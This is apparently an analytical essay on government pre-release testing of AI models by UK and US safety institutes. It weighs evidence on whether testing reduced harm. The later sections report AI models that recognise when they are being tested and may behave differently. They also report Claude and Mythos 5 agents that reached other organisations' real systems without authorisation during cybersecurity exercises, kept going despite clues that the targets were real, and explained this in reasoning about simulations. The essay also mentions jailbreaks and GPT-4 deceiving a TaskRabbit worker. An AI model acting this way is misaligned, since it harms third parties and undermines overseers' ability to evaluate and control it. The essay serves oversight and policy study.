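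These accounts are specific enough to be convincing evidence that testing changed something. But they come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored. The American government offers no separate check, since NIST refers readers to the two companies' posts for the improvements. Neither post mentions a delayed or cancelled release, and all the changes concerned safeguards or security flaws.

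The fixes also give only mixed support for testing models before release. American testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped them understand its design, but they attacked the version already on sale. Anthropic's testers found flaws both before and after release. OpenAI concluded that a continuing partnership can be worth more than a single test before a launch.

### Whether the fixes reduced harm

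Neither company estimated how many attacks its repairs had prevented, and probably neither could have, because that would require knowing who else would have found each flaw and what they would have done with it. The nearest available measure is the effort an attack takes. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older one's safeguards against biological misuse with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to invent a new method for the newer one. That is roughly 40 times the effort, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended fields. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems.

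In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models' safeguards resisted attacks. The institute attributed most of the variation to how much work developers had put into the safeguards. Outside testers can therefore help by finding weaknesses for developers to work on.

Such work can keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only a limited time. The institute reported that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and people who download a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. A repair to a closed model may therefore give defenders less than a year. They could use that time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak, but whether they do depends on other parts of government.

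### Where tests fall short

Shevlane and colleagues predicted many of the weaknesses that later appeared. They warned that poor prompting could hide an ability, noting that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance.

The UK institute has since measured how much testers' effort affects results. Its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave to one model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points. With their best set-up, the model reached a 25% success rate while generating only about 13% as much text as it needed with an unimproved one. The institute warns that it may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot train them further. A developer that allows testers less than a week, as Anthropic did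 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaves them too little time for two weeks of improvements.

A model may also behave better when its surroundings resemble a test. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Claude Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

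One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The AI Security Institute used it to look for signs that three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, and found none. The institute acknowledged that the method could miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

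Rare behaviour is hard to catch even in a perfectly realistic test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. The chance that it never does so in 122 test runs is about 89% (0.999^122). If customers then give the model a million tasks, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times.

Other harms arise only when people use a product. In a UK survey of 2,028 people, a third said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. When one companion service broke down, users posted on its online forum at more than 30 times the normal rate, and many described something like withdrawal. UK AISI learned this from surveys and forum posts, and could not have learned it by questioning an unreleased model.

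Tests for dangerous abilities can also draw attention away from familiar harms. When the UK institute narrowed its focus to security in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told Fortune (2025) that a range of harms risked going unaddressed. He pointed to well-established problems with bias, discrimination and privacy. Shevlane and colleagues had left out risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society, because examining a model reveals less about them.

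### Harm caused by testing

The 2023 paper also warned that evaluations could themselves cause harm, though its example was less serious than the consequences seen three years later. In the example, ARC Evals had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the exercises. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a batch this search had missed. It then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access,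 and found no further cases as serious.

In July the company had explained the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought this reasoning had been biased in favour of continuing the task. In the most serious case, researchers re-ran the model from several points with stronger clues that the targets were real. The model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluator who had only read the model's explanation would have been less concerned.

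Anthropic's tests before release had not warned it of behaviour this severe. The company had never run a test that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and offered no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real settings. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or better recognition of tests. Anthropic missed the problem despite having complete access to its own models, so more time and access would not guarantee that government testers would find the next one.

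The British incident of July 2026 had different causes, since the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute found that an error in some of its prompts had made the task seem impossible to complete within the permitted scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. It admitted that it had once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert member of the public had prevented it.

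These events made testing harder to arrange. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models while it strengthened its defences, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported. In September it launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, and found no clear explanation for the change. British testers therefore had no early access to the successor to the model that had caused most of the trouble, when an independent check would have been most valuable.

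### What officials could have expected

None of the results from 2025 and 2026 was available when Rishi Sunak obtained the companies' agreement in May 2023. Officials could have known about ARC Evals' early tests and the general argument that models have unpredictable abilities. Shevlane and colleagues published that same month, but they had discussed their ideas at two events in February, including a workshop on evaluating dangerous capabilities that Leung helped to organise. Specialists were therefore discussing the scientific case before the decision, though this does not show that the prime minister had heard it. Anderljung and colleagues published too late to have influenced him.

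If officials chose testing on its merits, they should have compared it with other options, but no public record shows such a comparison from before May 2023, when the government settled on testing. Officials certainly knew of other options by the autumn. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, sent on 5 October 2023, answers questions about nine areas of safety. Red-teaming and evaluation made up one area, and others included information sharing, the security of model weights, ways to report vulnerabilities, and labels for AI-generated material. But the government was asking what a company did in each area, not which area would teach officials the most.

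The institutes also did only part of what the scientific case would lead us to expect. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report worrying results and monitor models after release, because tests could not anticipate everything. A government that cared mainly about the quality of its evidence would have built a reporting system alongside its testing programme. DSIT proposed one in 2023, but in October 2026 the Cabinet Office was still examining how to identify and report serious incidents. Lack of staff may explain some of the delay, but the delay is harder to explain if officials had ranked each instrument by what it would reveal.

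The agencies' response to disappointing results is better evidence that they chose testing on its merits. UK AISI made its alignment tests more realistic and began measuring how often models cheat in evaluations. After the July incident, it introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditing and monitoring might fail as models improve. Agencies that valued testing only for appearances would have had little reason to study its weaknesses or publish them.

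Some work has moved beyond tests before release. NIST reports that the US institute has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. The Institute for Security and Technology wants governments to rely more on gradual release and on monitoring models in use, and sees NIST's work in 2026 heading that way. We would expect these changes from agencies that learn from evidence, but they came years after the agencies first chose testing, and the specialists who made them had careers in evaluation.

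The 17-day loss of access in September 2026 provides better evidence. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September, which American officials wanted to examine first. If Britain valued testing for its results, it had good reason to test the released versions and seek more dependable early access to the next models. The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, but the British government still tabled its clause on inspecting AI companies later that month. It was seeking legal authority partly so that it could test models, which is hard to explain if testing was only a substitute for that authority.
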